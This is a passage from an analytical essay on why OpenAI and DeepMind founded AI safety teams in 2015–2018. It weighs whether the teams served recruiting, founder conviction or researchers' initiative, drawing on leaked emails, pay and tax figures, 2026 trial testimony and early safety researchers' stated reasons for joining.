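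The researcher-led account explains who started the teams better than it explains why the labs agreed to fund them. Leaders might have agreed because they shared the researchers' worry, as the conviction account holds. They might have agreed because a scientist they badly wanted for other work wouldn't have come otherwise, which would make it a recruiting decision. Or they might not have minded paying a few salaries to keep clever people happy.

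At DeepMind, the view that founders wanted safety work is hard to separate from the view that researchers did. Legg was a researcher who worried about AGI and argued with the Singularity Institute about how to make it safe. He then became a founder and could largely approve safety work himself.

The safety researchers also had concerns about matters outside their own projects. In January 2018, OpenAI was considering an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to raise money. Altman warned Musk that some of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about it, and said he would ask all staff for their views. Musk rejected the plan ten days later because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility, so it is impossible to tell how much the safety team's objections mattered.

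### Would the teams have existed if they had drawn no one?

A founder's interest in recruiting and his concern for safety could overlap almost completely. For Hassabis, recruiting was part of the safety plan. The *Book review* describes his hope of managing the risks by getting the best AI developers onto a single team, rather like the Manhattan Project. Altman made the same comparison in May 2015, when he told Musk that many of the top 50 or so people in the field might join. By January 2018, Brockman was listing safety work among the things OpenAI needed to keep its "moral high ground".

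The accounts differ on whether a lab would still have had a safety team if no capabilities researcher had joined, stayed or accepted lower pay because of it. On the recruiting view, the lab would have had no reason to pay for the team. On the conviction account, it would have paid anyway because the founders wanted the research. On the researcher-led account, the team would also have existed, as long as the lab was willing to permit it without getting anything in return.

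A sincere interest in safety doesn't by itself show whether a lab created its team to recruit researchers. Suppose again that a team costs $2.0 million a year and its research has no use in products. The lab's leaders may still be willing to spend something on safety for its own sake. The table adds that amount to the gains from recruiting, using invented numbers.

| Invented case | Gains from recruiting | What leaders would pay for safety itself | Total | Does the team exist? | Would it exist if it drew no one? |
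|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong conviction | $1.0M | $2.5M | $3.5M | Yes | Yes |
| No conviction | $2.2M | $0 | $2.2M | Yes | No |
| Mild conviction | $1.6M | $0.5M | $2.1M | Yes | No |

Leaders with a mild conviction about safety might fill their private emails with real concern, but they would not pay for a safety team that stopped attracting people. If their conviction were strong, they might talk about recruiting all the time, but it would affect only the size of the team. For example, they might pay for five safety researchers out of principle and add three more because the team helped with hiring. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how much the leaders would have spent on safety for its own sake, which founders seldom write down.

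DeepMind would probably have had at least a small safety team even if it hadn't helped with recruiting. Legg had a plan for safety research before DeepMind existed, and he kept raising the subject with applicants who thought it was absurd. OpenAI is harder to judge. Altman called safety a requirement but didn't propose any research on it, and the people who did the research came later. A few of them might have been hired even if none of their colleagues had cared about safety, but the 2015 emails contain no evidence that the founders would have sought them out.

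Donors complicate the test. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, who was passing messages between Musk and the other founders, reported a conversation with Altman. Altman had told her that Karnofsky disliked the plan for a for-profit company and might give substantially more if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, though Karnofsky hadn't firmly committed to anything. Nobody mentioned the safety team, but closing it would hardly have encouraged Karnofsky to give more, so OpenAI might have kept the team even if it attracted no researchers and the leaders privately doubted the risk.

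## How hard the labs competed for researchers, 2015–2018

OpenAI could never hire all the scientists it wanted at ordinary salaries, so it may have needed other ways to attract them, such as a safety team. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at the new lab "massive counteroffers" the next day to try to kill it. He added that DeepMind was already cornering people at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and asked if he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Ilya Sutskever had given a firm yes, and offered to phone anyone who was wavering.

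Altman was passing on a rumour. His emails from that day, in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, don't show whether DeepMind ever made the offers, and DeepMind's account isn't public. But he took the rumour seriously enough that, the day after the launch, OpenAI raised its founding researchers' salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each of them to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

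Competition with richer rivals was already part of the reason OpenAI announced a $1 billion commitment at its launch. In November, Musk had told Greg Brockman that OpenAI should announce much more than $100 million to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. He suggested $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't.

The founders cared so much about a few individuals because they thought AI was short of ideas. Sutskever told Musk in February 2016 that "powerful ideas are produced by top people" and that large computing clusters mattered less. OpenAI's spending fits this view. Its 2016 tax return, which the website Siviq reproduces, shows $7.1 million for pay and benefits and $2.3 million for cloud computing. By July 2017 Sutskever wanted far more computing power, but in an email that OpenAI later published he still described the lab as "bottlenecked by number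 of smart people trying out ideas".

### The offers OpenAI had to beat

On 21 February 2016, as OpenAI was making its first round of full-time offers since its launch, Brockman asked Musk for advice on pay. New recruits would get a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000, which a performance review could cut to nothing or raise well above that amount. The founding researchers received $275,000 and some stock from Y Combinator.

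Brockman also listed what other companies were paying or offering four researchers. Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman had already joined OpenAI, while Andrew Tulloch of Facebook and Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain were still deciding. Brockman planned to give Goodfellow the same terms as the founders. The table compares those figures with OpenAI's offers before stock.

| Researcher | Rival employer | Rival pay per year | OpenAI's offer, before stock | Difference |
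|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaremba | Facebook (verbal offer) | About $1,250,000 | $275,000 | $975,000 less (78%) |
| Tulloch | Facebook (current pay) | $800,000 | $300,000, including bonus | $500,000 less (63%) |
| Goodfellow | Google (current pay) | $765,000 | $275,000 | $490,000 less (64%) |
| Schulman | DeepMind (offer) | $250,000 | $275,000 | $25,000 more (10%) |

Three of these researchers would have had to give up well over half their pay, a much larger share than the 20% or so that the biologists Scott Stern studied gave up for scientific freedom. Tulloch was "very close to saying yes" but worried about the size of the cut. Goodfellow said money wasn't his main concern, though he wanted to be able to buy a house in the Bay Area.

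Schulman, by contrast, agreed to join when the salary was still $175,000, $75,000 less than DeepMind had offered him. The raise after the launch closed that gap, although he thought he could easily have pushed DeepMind up to $300,000.

DeepMind's low offer was one opening offer to one researcher, and we don't know what Facebook would have paid him. It is therefore weak evidence that both AGI labs could pay researchers less because of their missions.

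The table probably overstates the sacrifices, because the OpenAI column omits stock, while most of Goodfellow's pay at Google and much of Tulloch's at Facebook was stock. Brockman admitted that Y Combinator's stock was hard to value, but he valued 0.12% of it at $125,000, after a steep discount for the eight years before anyone could sell it. At that rate, the founders' 0.25% was worth about $260,000. If Goodfellow had received that much each year, his loss would have been about $230,000 instead of $490,000.

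The people on the list also aren't typical. Brockman was writing about people who had joined OpenAI or were seriously considering it. Researchers who would never have taken a 60% pay cut had no reason to consider joining, so the table doesn't show what an average scientist would give up.

Still, high pay wasn't always enough to attract good researchers. According to Brockman, Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash. He didn't think "anyone good" was accepting, but gave no reason. OpenAI paid interns $9,000 a month, while Facebook paid the same plus free housing and Google paid about $11,000 in all. Brockman thought OpenAI might have lost one undecided candidate because of the difference.

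He ended by asking whether to hold firm on these offers. Musk replied that night, "Let's go higher." He wrote that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind", and that he was willing to revisit what existing staff earned.

### What the labs ended up paying

OpenAI did go higher, at least for Goodfellow. As a nonprofit, it had to disclose what it paid its officers and best-paid employees, and ProPublica's *Openai Inc* collects the figures. Goodfellow received $808,243 in 2016, although he only joined in March. His base pay was $208,243, close to nine months at the $275,000 a year that Brockman had planned. The remaining $600,000 equals his yearly stock at Google. This could be a coincidence, but it looks as if OpenAI matched Google for the first year. If so, Goodfellow gave up very little that year, whatever OpenAI originally offered.

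Sutskever gave up much more. OpenAI paid him $1.9 million in 2016, and at the 2026 trial he testified that he had turned down $6 million a year from Google, according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026). He was recalling an offer from ten years earlier, and his OpenAI shares were by then worth about $7 billion, but his testimony fits what he said at the time. In *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, Metz (2018) quoted him as saying he had refused offers for "multiple times" what he accepted. Metz also reported that the 2016 figures for Sutskever and Goodfellow included signing bonuses, so Sutskever's usual pay was lower, at about $749,000 in 2017.

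Other researchers' pay rose after they joined. Schulman's went from $275,000 in 2016 to about $719,000 in 2017, then fell to about $542,000 in 2018. Zaremba received about $509,000 in 2017, still less than half of Facebook's verbal offer. In its tax return for 2017, OpenAI reported $15.8 million in pay and benefits, more than double the year before. Some of that increase came from having more staff, and some from higher individual pay, such as Schulman's.

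OpenAI kept losing researchers despite the higher pay. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk, "We lose people on comp [compensation] currently, but pretty much only on comp." He was arguing for a major expansion of OpenAI in the same email, so he had a reason to describe the problem as one that money could solve. The departures Metz listed were more varied. Goodfellow had gone back to Google after 11 months, but Pieter Abbeel and two colleagues had left to start a robotics company, and Andrej Karpathy had gone to run AI at Tesla, Musk's own company.

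If Brockman was right, some researchers left OpenAI for rivals that paid much more, and neither its safety work nor anything else it offered was enough to keep them. The safety work could still have persuaded others to stay for less than they could earn elsewhere, and a list of people who left over pay would not show this.

DeepMind's pay is much harder to work out because it published only totals. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* reported that DeepMind spent £104.7 million on "staff costs and other related costs" in 2016, up from £44.2 million in 2015. These totals also covered travel, office hardware and software. Estimates of its headcount differed too. The New York Times' *Tech companies go for broke on AI talent* calculated an average of $345,000 based on 400 employees. Business Insider's *DeepMind's financials hint just how much tech giants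 are willing to spend* (2017) put the number of employees between 500 and 600. With 600, the average would be £175,000, or about $230,000. Schulman's $250,000 offer falls between these two averages, so it probably wasn't unusually low for DeepMind.

DeepMind could afford to keep bidding for researchers because its parent company, Alphabet, made $19 billion in 2016. DeepMind itself lost £123.5 million that year, and all its revenue came from other parts of Alphabet. By 2018 its staff costs had reached £398 million, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*. That was about nine times the 2015 figure, though DeepMind also had many more employees.

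Competition for researchers extended beyond the two labs. In 2017, The New York Times reported that ordinary AI specialists, including people just out of a PhD, could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. Six of the University of Washington's 20 AI professors were on full or partial leave to work for companies. Element AI, a lab in Montreal, estimated that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide could do serious AI research. By April 2018 its estimate had risen to 22,000, but the head of one start-up told the Times that demand was probably growing faster than supply.

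By Stern's figures, the earlier invented example holds only for researchers who could earn $500,000 a year elsewhere. Some could, but that was the top of the ordinary pay range.

Luke Zettlemoyer, who earned about $180,000 at the University of Washington, turned down a job at a Google lab that he said would have paid more than three times as much. He chose the nonprofit Allen Institute, which let him keep teaching. Nobody has documented a researcher making a similar choice because of a colleague's safety research.

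### Whom the bidding was for

The best-documented pay cuts came too early for a safety team to have caused them. Sutskever, Zaremba and Schulman agreed to join OpenAI in 2015, when it had no safety team. They might have expected it to start one, or trusted its mission more generally, but neither would show that employing safety researchers led them to accept less pay. The raise after the launch can't explain why they joined, because they had already agreed to.

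All the bidding in the emails was for capabilities researchers. There is no evidence yet that the labs competed for alignment researchers in the same way. OpenAI listed "building a safety team" among its accomplishments in its tax return for 2016, so the team dates from that year or earlier, before its first public mention in June 2017. But the best-paid employees in the returns for 2016 and 2017 were mostly well-known deep-learning scientists, such as Schulman, Abbeel and Zaremba. Dario Amodei, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, first appears in the return for 2018, with pay of $384,167. By then he was a research director, so his pay doesn't show what an alignment researcher could earn.

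This doesn't prove that safety researchers were cheap to hire, because the returns name only the best-paid staff. Someone missing from the 2017 list could still have earned up to about $424,000. But it would make sense if they were cheap to hire, because although there were few alignment researchers in 2016, few employers wanted one. A machine-learning scientist willing to work on other problems could ask Google or Facebook for a better offer.

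The recruiting view works best if safety researchers were cheap and the people they attracted were expensive, so it doesn't require labs to have bid against each other for safety researchers. At OpenAI's standard salary of $175,000, Goodfellow's pay for 2016 would have covered four safety researchers for a year, with some money left over. If a small safety team had persuaded one scientist of his standing to come without a large bonus, the lab would have recovered much of the team's cost. A star could also bring in others. "You are hiring everyone they attract," the start-up head told Metz. None of this shows that any star joined because of a safety team, but one or two such hires would have been enough to justify the cost.

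Competition for researchers can't be the whole explanation, because other companies faced it too. Google Brain, Facebook's lab and Microsoft Research hired from the same small pool, and their parent companies all opened AI labs in Toronto and Montreal to find more people. None of the three research groups is known to have had a dedicated AGI safety team in these years, even though researchers at Google Brain did most of the work on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. OpenAI may have had to offer something else because rich companies could pay more, but DeepMind had Google's money and built a safety team anyway. A better explanation is that the people in charge had different views about AGI. Shane Legg had been warning about its dangers since before he co-founded DeepMind, while Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg publicly called such fears "farfetched".

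## What the labs' leaders said about safety and recruiting

OpenAI's leaders often wrote to each other about what would attract researchers. In the private emails released so far, they mentioned nonprofit status, openness, pay and the sense of being on the right side, but never plainly said that safety research would help them hire. Greg Brockman came closest to saying so in January 2018, at least a year after OpenAI formed a safety team.

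The table lists the main passages in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* where a leader linked something to hiring.

| Date | Writer | What would attract or keep researchers | What the same email said about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2015 | Altman | Musk's public support | It should be a requirement |
| 22 November 2015 | Brockman | Neutrality and a focus on humanity | Nothing |
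| 8 December 2015 | Musk, then Altman | The lab's goal and nonprofit structure | Nothing |
| 11 December 2015 | Altman | "Do the right thing" | Nothing by name |
| 2 January 2016 | Sutskever | Openness | A reason to share less later |
| 19 February 2016 | Musk | An impressive result | Nothing, though parts are redacted |
| 21–22 February 2016 | Brockman, then Musk | Pay | Nothing |
| 31 January 2018 | Brockman | Pay, and possibly the "moral high ground" | OpenAI should do more of it |

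### Writing the launch message

On 22 November 2015, about three weeks before OpenAI's launch, Brockman sent Musk a draft of the announcement. Brockman thought it "mostly important" that the message appeal to researchers, or at least to those OpenAI wanted to hire. He hoped the lab would enter the field "as a neutral group" and get people talking about humanity winning, whichever company was ahead. He called this the best way to "bootstrap ourselves into being a leading research institution".

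Brockman was therefore treating public benefit partly as a way to build the lab. He may also have thought it was right. But a lab can stay neutral between companies without paying anyone to study the dangers of AI, so his email doesn't explain why a lab would create a safety team.

Musk wanted the announcement to appeal more to the general public, with a link at the end to a longer version for recruiting. By 8 December his emphasis had changed. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," he told Altman, and he wasn't sure Brockman "totally gets that". This is odd, because Brockman himself had argued for a message aimed at researchers. Nothing in the archive from the 16 days in between explains the change.

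Musk included his own version of the opening paragraphs. He described a nonprofit with no duty to make money, which would spread AI widely so that its power didn't end up in a few hands. He warned that the outcome was uncertain and that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". He hoped the goal and the structure would be "what matters most to the best in the field". Altman rewrote the middle about an hour later but didn't change the lines about pay.

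Here the founders very nearly describe a compensating differential, since they were asking scientists to accept less money in return for a goal and a nonprofit structure they believed in. The goal was AI that benefits humanity, which arguably includes making it safe, but neither draft contains the word "safe" or mentions research on risks. If Musk and Altman had thought such research would attract top scientists, these paragraphs would have been an obvious place to mention it.

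The text changed again before the launch three days later. A warning that "the work is difficult" replaced the admission of low pay, which the public never saw. Someone also added the word "safely" to the hope of distributing AI widely, but that hardly made the text a recruiting campaign based on safety.

The founders may have had a practical reason to leave safety out. A new lab hiring from Google and Facebook could easily have put people off by dwelling on how AI might kill everyone, given how Shane Legg's applicants at DeepMind reacted to the subject. The lab could still have raised it privately with candidates who cared, but the archive wouldn't show this because it contains almost no correspondence with candidates.

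On the day of the launch, Altman wrote to Musk that the new recruits were responding to rumoured counteroffers from DeepMind by saying that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. That might have meant preventing harm from AI, but it might equally have meant working for a nonprofit, publishing research, or not working for Google. The remark was also second-hand, and the recruits were talking to their new boss on a day when everyone was excited.

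Musk wrote something similar to the whole team that afternoon. He said that OpenAI was "outmanned and outgunned" by its rivals, "but we have right on our side and that counts for a lot". He then told them that hiring the best people was the lab's most important consideration. So OpenAI's leaders thought moral standing could partly make up for having less money, but they also raised the founding researchers' salaries the next day.

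### Sutskever on openness

The clearest statement of a recruiting motive in the archive is about openness. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted emailed Musk to warn that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. The email linked to a blog post that made the case. Musk forwarded it to Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and Sutskever replied within an hour.

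Sutskever explained that the post was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system becomes vastly more capable in a very short time. If that happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing all of OpenAI's work would make it easier for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". But he considered sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup."

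Eleven weeks later, Brockman drafted answers for a fact-checker at Wired, who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He wrote that the lab would always do whatever was most likely to benefit the world. He said this meant giving the research away for now, though it might later be better to hold back a dangerous technology. Musk approved the answers, which didn't mention recruiting.

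Brockman's answer could have been honest, because publishing might have been good for the world as well as for hiring. But someone who read only the public explanation would not have known that hiring was a factor. OpenAI's public statements about safety could be incomplete in the same way. This is a larger problem for DeepMind, because most of the evidence there is public statements.

Sutskever's email doesn't show that OpenAI also used safety work to recruit. Openness was easy to offer scientists, who already wanted to publish and were used to giving up pay for it. A safety team costs money, and most scientists weren't asking for one. In this exchange, safety also conflicted with hiring, since worry about safety was a reason to publish less. Sutskever put hiring first for the time being, apparently because he thought the danger was still some way off. He gave no sign of worrying that candidates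 would share the correspondent's objection, as he might have if he had regarded safety as one of the lab's main attractions.

### A team the leaders seldom mentioned

OpenAI was building its safety team by 2016, but its leaders didn't discuss the team when they wrote about hiring that year. In his February email about pay, Brockman asked whether to tell one candidate to join only if he was "excited enough" to accept a large cut. He didn't say what the candidate should be excited about. Two days earlier, Musk had suggested attracting people by getting a significant result within six to nine months, so that "key talent around the world" would take notice.

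Sutskever's progress reports also don't mention the safety team. On 12 June 2017 he sent Musk an update on computing power, robotics and a bot that played the video game Dota 2. The next day, OpenAI announced the backflip project and described it as typical of its safety team's work. Sutskever hadn't mentioned the project, unless it was among the "few more cool smaller projects" he left for another time.

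A month later, he wrote that "to be in the business of building safe AGI", OpenAI needed the best results in the field each year, many more processors, more staff and a large advantage in hardware. He didn't list safety research. The closest item in the email was a progress report on adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as images, that someone has altered to fool an AI system. Sutskever expected OpenAI to solve that problem completely by the end of August.

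If Sutskever valued the team as a way to recruit, he had a good opportunity to say so, because the same email argued that OpenAI was short of people and should grow from 55 staff to 200. But his silence about the team is also some evidence against the view that OpenAI's founders created it out of conviction. It fits better with the researcher-led account, in which the leaders only had to permit the work. Or he may have been focusing on what Musk most wanted to know, which was whether OpenAI could keep up with Google.

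Sutskever showed some concern about the risks. In September 2017 he told Musk and Altman that AI experts who dismissed safety had the wrong attitude, and that they dismissed it because they didn't really believe they would build AGI. On a call that month, he suggested that a new company's mission could be to minimise existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) by building "friendly AGI". This concern doesn't mean he paid much attention to the few people who studied safety.

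### "Our biggest tool"

On 31 January 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He threatened to cut his involvement to almost nothing unless things improved. Brockman replied that night with a plan for a major expansion that included a section on what he called the moral high ground.

"Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," Brockman wrote, and he listed four things OpenAI had to do to keep it:

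- try its best to remain a nonprofit;
- put more effort into the "safety/control problem", instead of "the fig leaf you've noted in other institutions";
- give governments policy advice they could trust;
- "be perceived as" providing a public good to the research community and keeping other labs honest and open.

Under the second item, Brockman gave a reason unrelated to reputation: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He also wanted OpenAI to make clear that it would not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

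Brockman may have meant that the moral high ground was a tool for recruiting, though he didn't say what it was for. He wanted OpenAI to grow from about 40 people at the beginning of 2017 to 900 at the end of 2020, and he admitted in the same email that it was losing people over pay. A lab in that position needs to offer something besides money, and researchers were the audience for his fourth item. In 2015 Altman and Musk had both described moral standing as an advantage against richer rivals. If Brockman did mean recruiting, he privately counted safety work among the things that helped OpenAI hire, as we would expect if the recruiting view were right.

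But the moral high ground could also have helped with donors, governments and other labs. Brockman had just been discussing fundraising and possible board members, and his third item was about governments. When he turned to recruiting later in the email, the only reason he gave for losing people was pay. If he had seen the moral high ground mainly as a way to recruit, that would have been a natural place to mention it.

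Brockman may also have been appealing to Musk, who had used the phrase himself. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI published notes of a September 2017 call in which Musk discussed turning the nonprofit into some kind of company, such as a B-corp, which has a public purpose as well as a duty to its investors. He said they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground", and that this was "absolutely vital". Brockman answered, "yep." Musk seems to have worried that OpenAI would stop looking like a philanthropic project once it could make a profit. Four months later, Brockman was trying to keep him involved, and it would have made sense to use an argument that Musk already accepted.

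Brockman probably meant the wider sense, that a good reputation helped with almost everything OpenAI wanted to do, including hiring. This gives the recruiting view some support, but less than it first appears to. If safety work also impressed donors and officials, it could have been worth paying for even if it brought in only a few researchers.

His remark about everyone dying is a reason to do safety research even if it impresses nobody. The contrast with a fig leaf could also come from concern for reputation, because a fig leaf doesn't help a lab's reputation if people can see through it, and by Brockman's account Musk had seen through other institutions' efforts. So a sincere founder and a shrewd recruiter would both have asked for real safety research. We can't tell from the email which Brockman was, and he could easily have been both.

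It also came too late to explain why OpenAI created the team. At most, it helps explain why the lab would keep and expand the team.

One item on the list can be checked against Brockman's journal. He told Musk that OpenAI must try its best to remain a nonprofit, but less than three months earlier, after breakfast with Sutskever, he had written in the journal that the "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp". OpenAI argues that the two men would have accepted a nonprofit if it could raise enough money, and "try our best" does leave room for failure. Still, Brockman sounded more attached to the nonprofit when he wrote to Musk than in private. According to its own timeline, OpenAI announced a for-profit arm with capped returns in March 2019. Brockman may have meant the item about safety more seriously, but it is reasonable to discount that a little too.

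### What Brockman said in court

Brockman testified over two days in early May 2026. The lawyers focused mostly on money and control, and it isn't clear that anyone asked him what the moral high ground was for. *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company’s For-Profit Pivot*, a report on the trial, cites his 2018 email for what it said about remaining a nonprofit, and misquotes "our biggest tool" as "our best tool".

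Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Brockman whether he had used Musk to help attract top talent. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse, Brockman replied that Musk was "very polarizing" and attracted some candidates but turned others off. A safety team could have had the same mixed effect.

Brockman also described recruiting Sutskever, the scientist whose answer Musk asked about on launch day. Local News Matters reports that Sutskever kept agreeing to leave Google and then wavering, until he told Brockman yes by text message as the launch approached. Musk had claimed a central role in persuading him. OpenAI's lawyers showed the jury another text, from November 2015, in which Sutskever worried that Musk's involvement would make the work "very stressful" and that it would be "hard to stop" because Musk was paying for it. His concern in that text was who would have power over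 the lab, not whether it would employ safety researchers.

Musk announced at a staff meeting in February 2018 that he was leaving OpenAI and planned to pursue AGI at Tesla. Brockman testified that Musk told the staff he would not work on safety because catching up was more important, and that there was no purpose in it "if the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not".

Josh Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that he told Musk in front of everyone that racing towards AGI was unsafe. Musk called him a jackass. At the next meeting, Dario Amodei gave Achiam a golden trophy of a jackass, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Achiam had also worried that Musk would compete with OpenAI for engineers.

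If Achiam and Brockman remembered this correctly, Musk dismissed safety in front of people he might want to hire, and at least a few of them disliked it. Their reaction is better evidence about the staff than the vague "do the right thing" of 2015, because they objected specifically to a lack of concern for safety. But we don't know how many of them agreed with Achiam, or whether any turned down a job at Tesla over it. Both witnesses also had a lot to lose if Musk won, since Achiam's stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million and Brockman's nearly $30 billion.

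### Who chose the emails

Musk's lawyers wanted to prove that OpenAI had promised to remain a charity, while OpenAI's lawyers wanted to prove that Musk had supported a for-profit and tried to control it. Both sides therefore had good reason to look for emails about the lab's structure, its money and Musk, but little reason to look for emails about why Brockman hired a particular safety researcher.

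The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the parties, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). She instructed them not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't settle what the founders had intended.

The lawyers could also change how a document read by quoting only part of it. In a court filing, Musk's side quoted him as wanting OpenAI to remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the fuller notes that OpenAI published, he was asking how to get from a nonprofit to a company that was essentially philanthropic. OpenAI called the shorter quotation cherry-picking, but it also chose which extracts to publish.

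Brockman's journal should be better evidence of his motives than his emails, because he wasn't trying to persuade anyone. Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026) reports that he told the court it contained "very deeply personal writings that were never meant for the world to see". But the lawyers chose which entries the public would see. The extracts that OpenAI published in January 2026 are mainly about fundraising, the lab's structure and what to do about Musk. In an entry from August 2017 that Musk's lawyers used, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" This suggests that he wanted to be rich, but we can't tell much from it about whether he also wanted AI to be safe.

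Many of the emails were also addressed to Musk, which makes it harder to tell why his colleagues said so little about the safety team. Musk feared AI, so colleagues who wanted to please him might have been expected to boast about the team. They seldom did, which suggests the team was not especially important to them or to him. But he was also obsessed with competition. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote in February 2016. His colleagues may have assumed he would rather hear about new hires and results.

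The most useful conversations probably didn't include Musk. If a scientist said he would join OpenAI only if it took safety seriously, he most likely said it to Brockman or Sutskever. Brockman testified that at a gathering in Napa in 2015, he and Altman talked to ten people they hoped to recruit. Nobody has published a record of what those people asked.

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that OpenAI's leaders created the safety team mainly to recruit. If they did, suppose there is a 30% chance that someone would have said so clearly in the released emails. If they didn't, no one would have said so. Since no one says so in the emails, her estimate should fall to about 41%. If she put the chance of such a statement at 80% instead of 30%, her estimate should fall to about 17%. The 30% figure seems more realistic, given how the lawyers chose the emails and who received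 them, so the lack of such a statement is only weak evidence against a deliberate plan to recruit through safety.

### DeepMind through its rivals' eyes

The same calculation produces almost no change for DeepMind, because no private emails between its founders about hiring are public. The founders' known statements don't reveal a recruiting motive either. Legg brought up AGI's dangers to test applicants. Hassabis, by Sebastian Mallaby's account, wanted to gather the best developers partly to keep AI safe, which makes safety a reason for recruiting rather than a way to attract recruits.

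Nearly all the opinions about DeepMind in the OpenAI emails are hostile. Musk thought it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Sutskever wrote that he and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". In a January 2018 email, Brockman claimed that Hassabis had originally created the Partnership on AI, an industry body, "to steal OpenAI's thunder".

These are a competitor's suspicions, so they don't show what Hassabis wanted. They are more informative about OpenAI. Brockman evidently thought a lab might start a public-spirited project to improve its standing against a rival, so he could have thought about OpenAI's own good works the same way. His similar comment about fig leaves doesn't name the institutions. DeepMind is an obvious candidate, but the email doesn't confirm it.

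DeepMind may also have been good at keeping people, though the evidence is slight. In February 2016 Brockman named Ian Goodfellow and Alex Graves as the two best scientists in the field whom OpenAI didn't have. He was interviewing Goodfellow but described Graves as "a DeepMind loyalist". Brockman didn't say why Graves was loyal, and the reason could have been the research, his colleagues, the pay or London.

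DeepMind's 2016 offer emails would help more than another interview with a founder, particularly if they mentioned the safety group to candidates for other work. It would also help to know why the lab hired Jan Leike and the others who joined that group, and whether anyone argued at the time that hiring them would help attract other scientists to DeepMind.

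## Who joined the safety teams in 2016–2018, and why

Most of the early safety researchers who have explained why they joined a lab were already worried about AI. They went to OpenAI and DeepMind largely because people there were building the most advanced systems. It is much harder to find anyone who took a capabilities job because of the safety researchers.

The table lists nine people who worked on safety at the two labs by the end of 2018. A blank in the last column doesn't mean the person had no reason for joining.

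| Researcher | Before joining | Joined | Role | Place in the team | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | | |
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | July 2016 | Research scientist, later team lead | Founding member | Talented colleagues and a good place to think about safety |
| Paul Christiano | PhD in learning theory | Some work there by June 2016 | Alignment researcher | Founding member | |
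| Joshua Achiam | PhD studies at Berkeley | Intern from summer or September 2017, employee from December | Safety researcher | Joined existing team | |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google Brain | By May 2018 | Safety researcher | Joined existing team | |
| Daniel Ziegler | Two weeks of a PhD at Stanford | Mid-2018 | Research engineer | Joined existing team | Thought its approach was the most promising |
| **DeepMind** | | | | | |
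| Laurent Orseau | | By June 2016 | Researcher | Already at the lab | |
| Jan Leike | Future of Humanity Institute | Around the end of 2016 | Research scientist | Joined a very small team | Wanted to do experiments and be where AGI might be built |
| Victoria Krakovna | PhD at Harvard | With Leike | Research scientist | Joined a very small team | Had become convinced that AI safety mattered |
| Pedro Ortega | PhD at Cambridge, then unclear | With Leike | Research scientist | Joined a very small team | |

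Several of these reasons come from the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The charity wanted to interest listeners in safety work, so its guests had some reason to make their jobs sound worthwhile. It also chose guests who cared about safety, so it was unlikely to invite someone who had joined a safety team for the salary.

### How OpenAI's team began

Amodei studied safety before he joined OpenAI. His speaker biography for Amodei and Horvitz's *Fireside Chat with Dario Amodei* describes his work at Google as "natural language processing and safety". When Wiblin asked him in July 2017 how he had ended up at OpenAI, Amodei said he had thought the lab had really talented researchers and was a good environment for thinking about safety alongside ongoing AI research (Wiblin, 2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*).

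Amodei didn't mention a safety team, and there probably wasn't one for him to join. A year after he arrived, he told Wiblin that the team was "so far, myself and Paul Christiano", with a third person due in a few weeks. OpenAI had credited four people with the backflip project the month before, but the team was smaller. Tom Brown, for instance, co-wrote the paper, but Amodei didn't count him as a member.

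Amodei also said that he hadn't been very involved in hiring "except on the safety side". So a safety researcher was helping to choose the other safety researchers, which fits the researcher-led account. If the founders had planned the team to impress scientists, they might have advertised safety jobs before they had anyone to do them. OpenAI's invitation to apply came in June 2017, almost a year after Amodei arrived. An advert from early 2016 would be evidence that the founders did plan the team to impress scientists.

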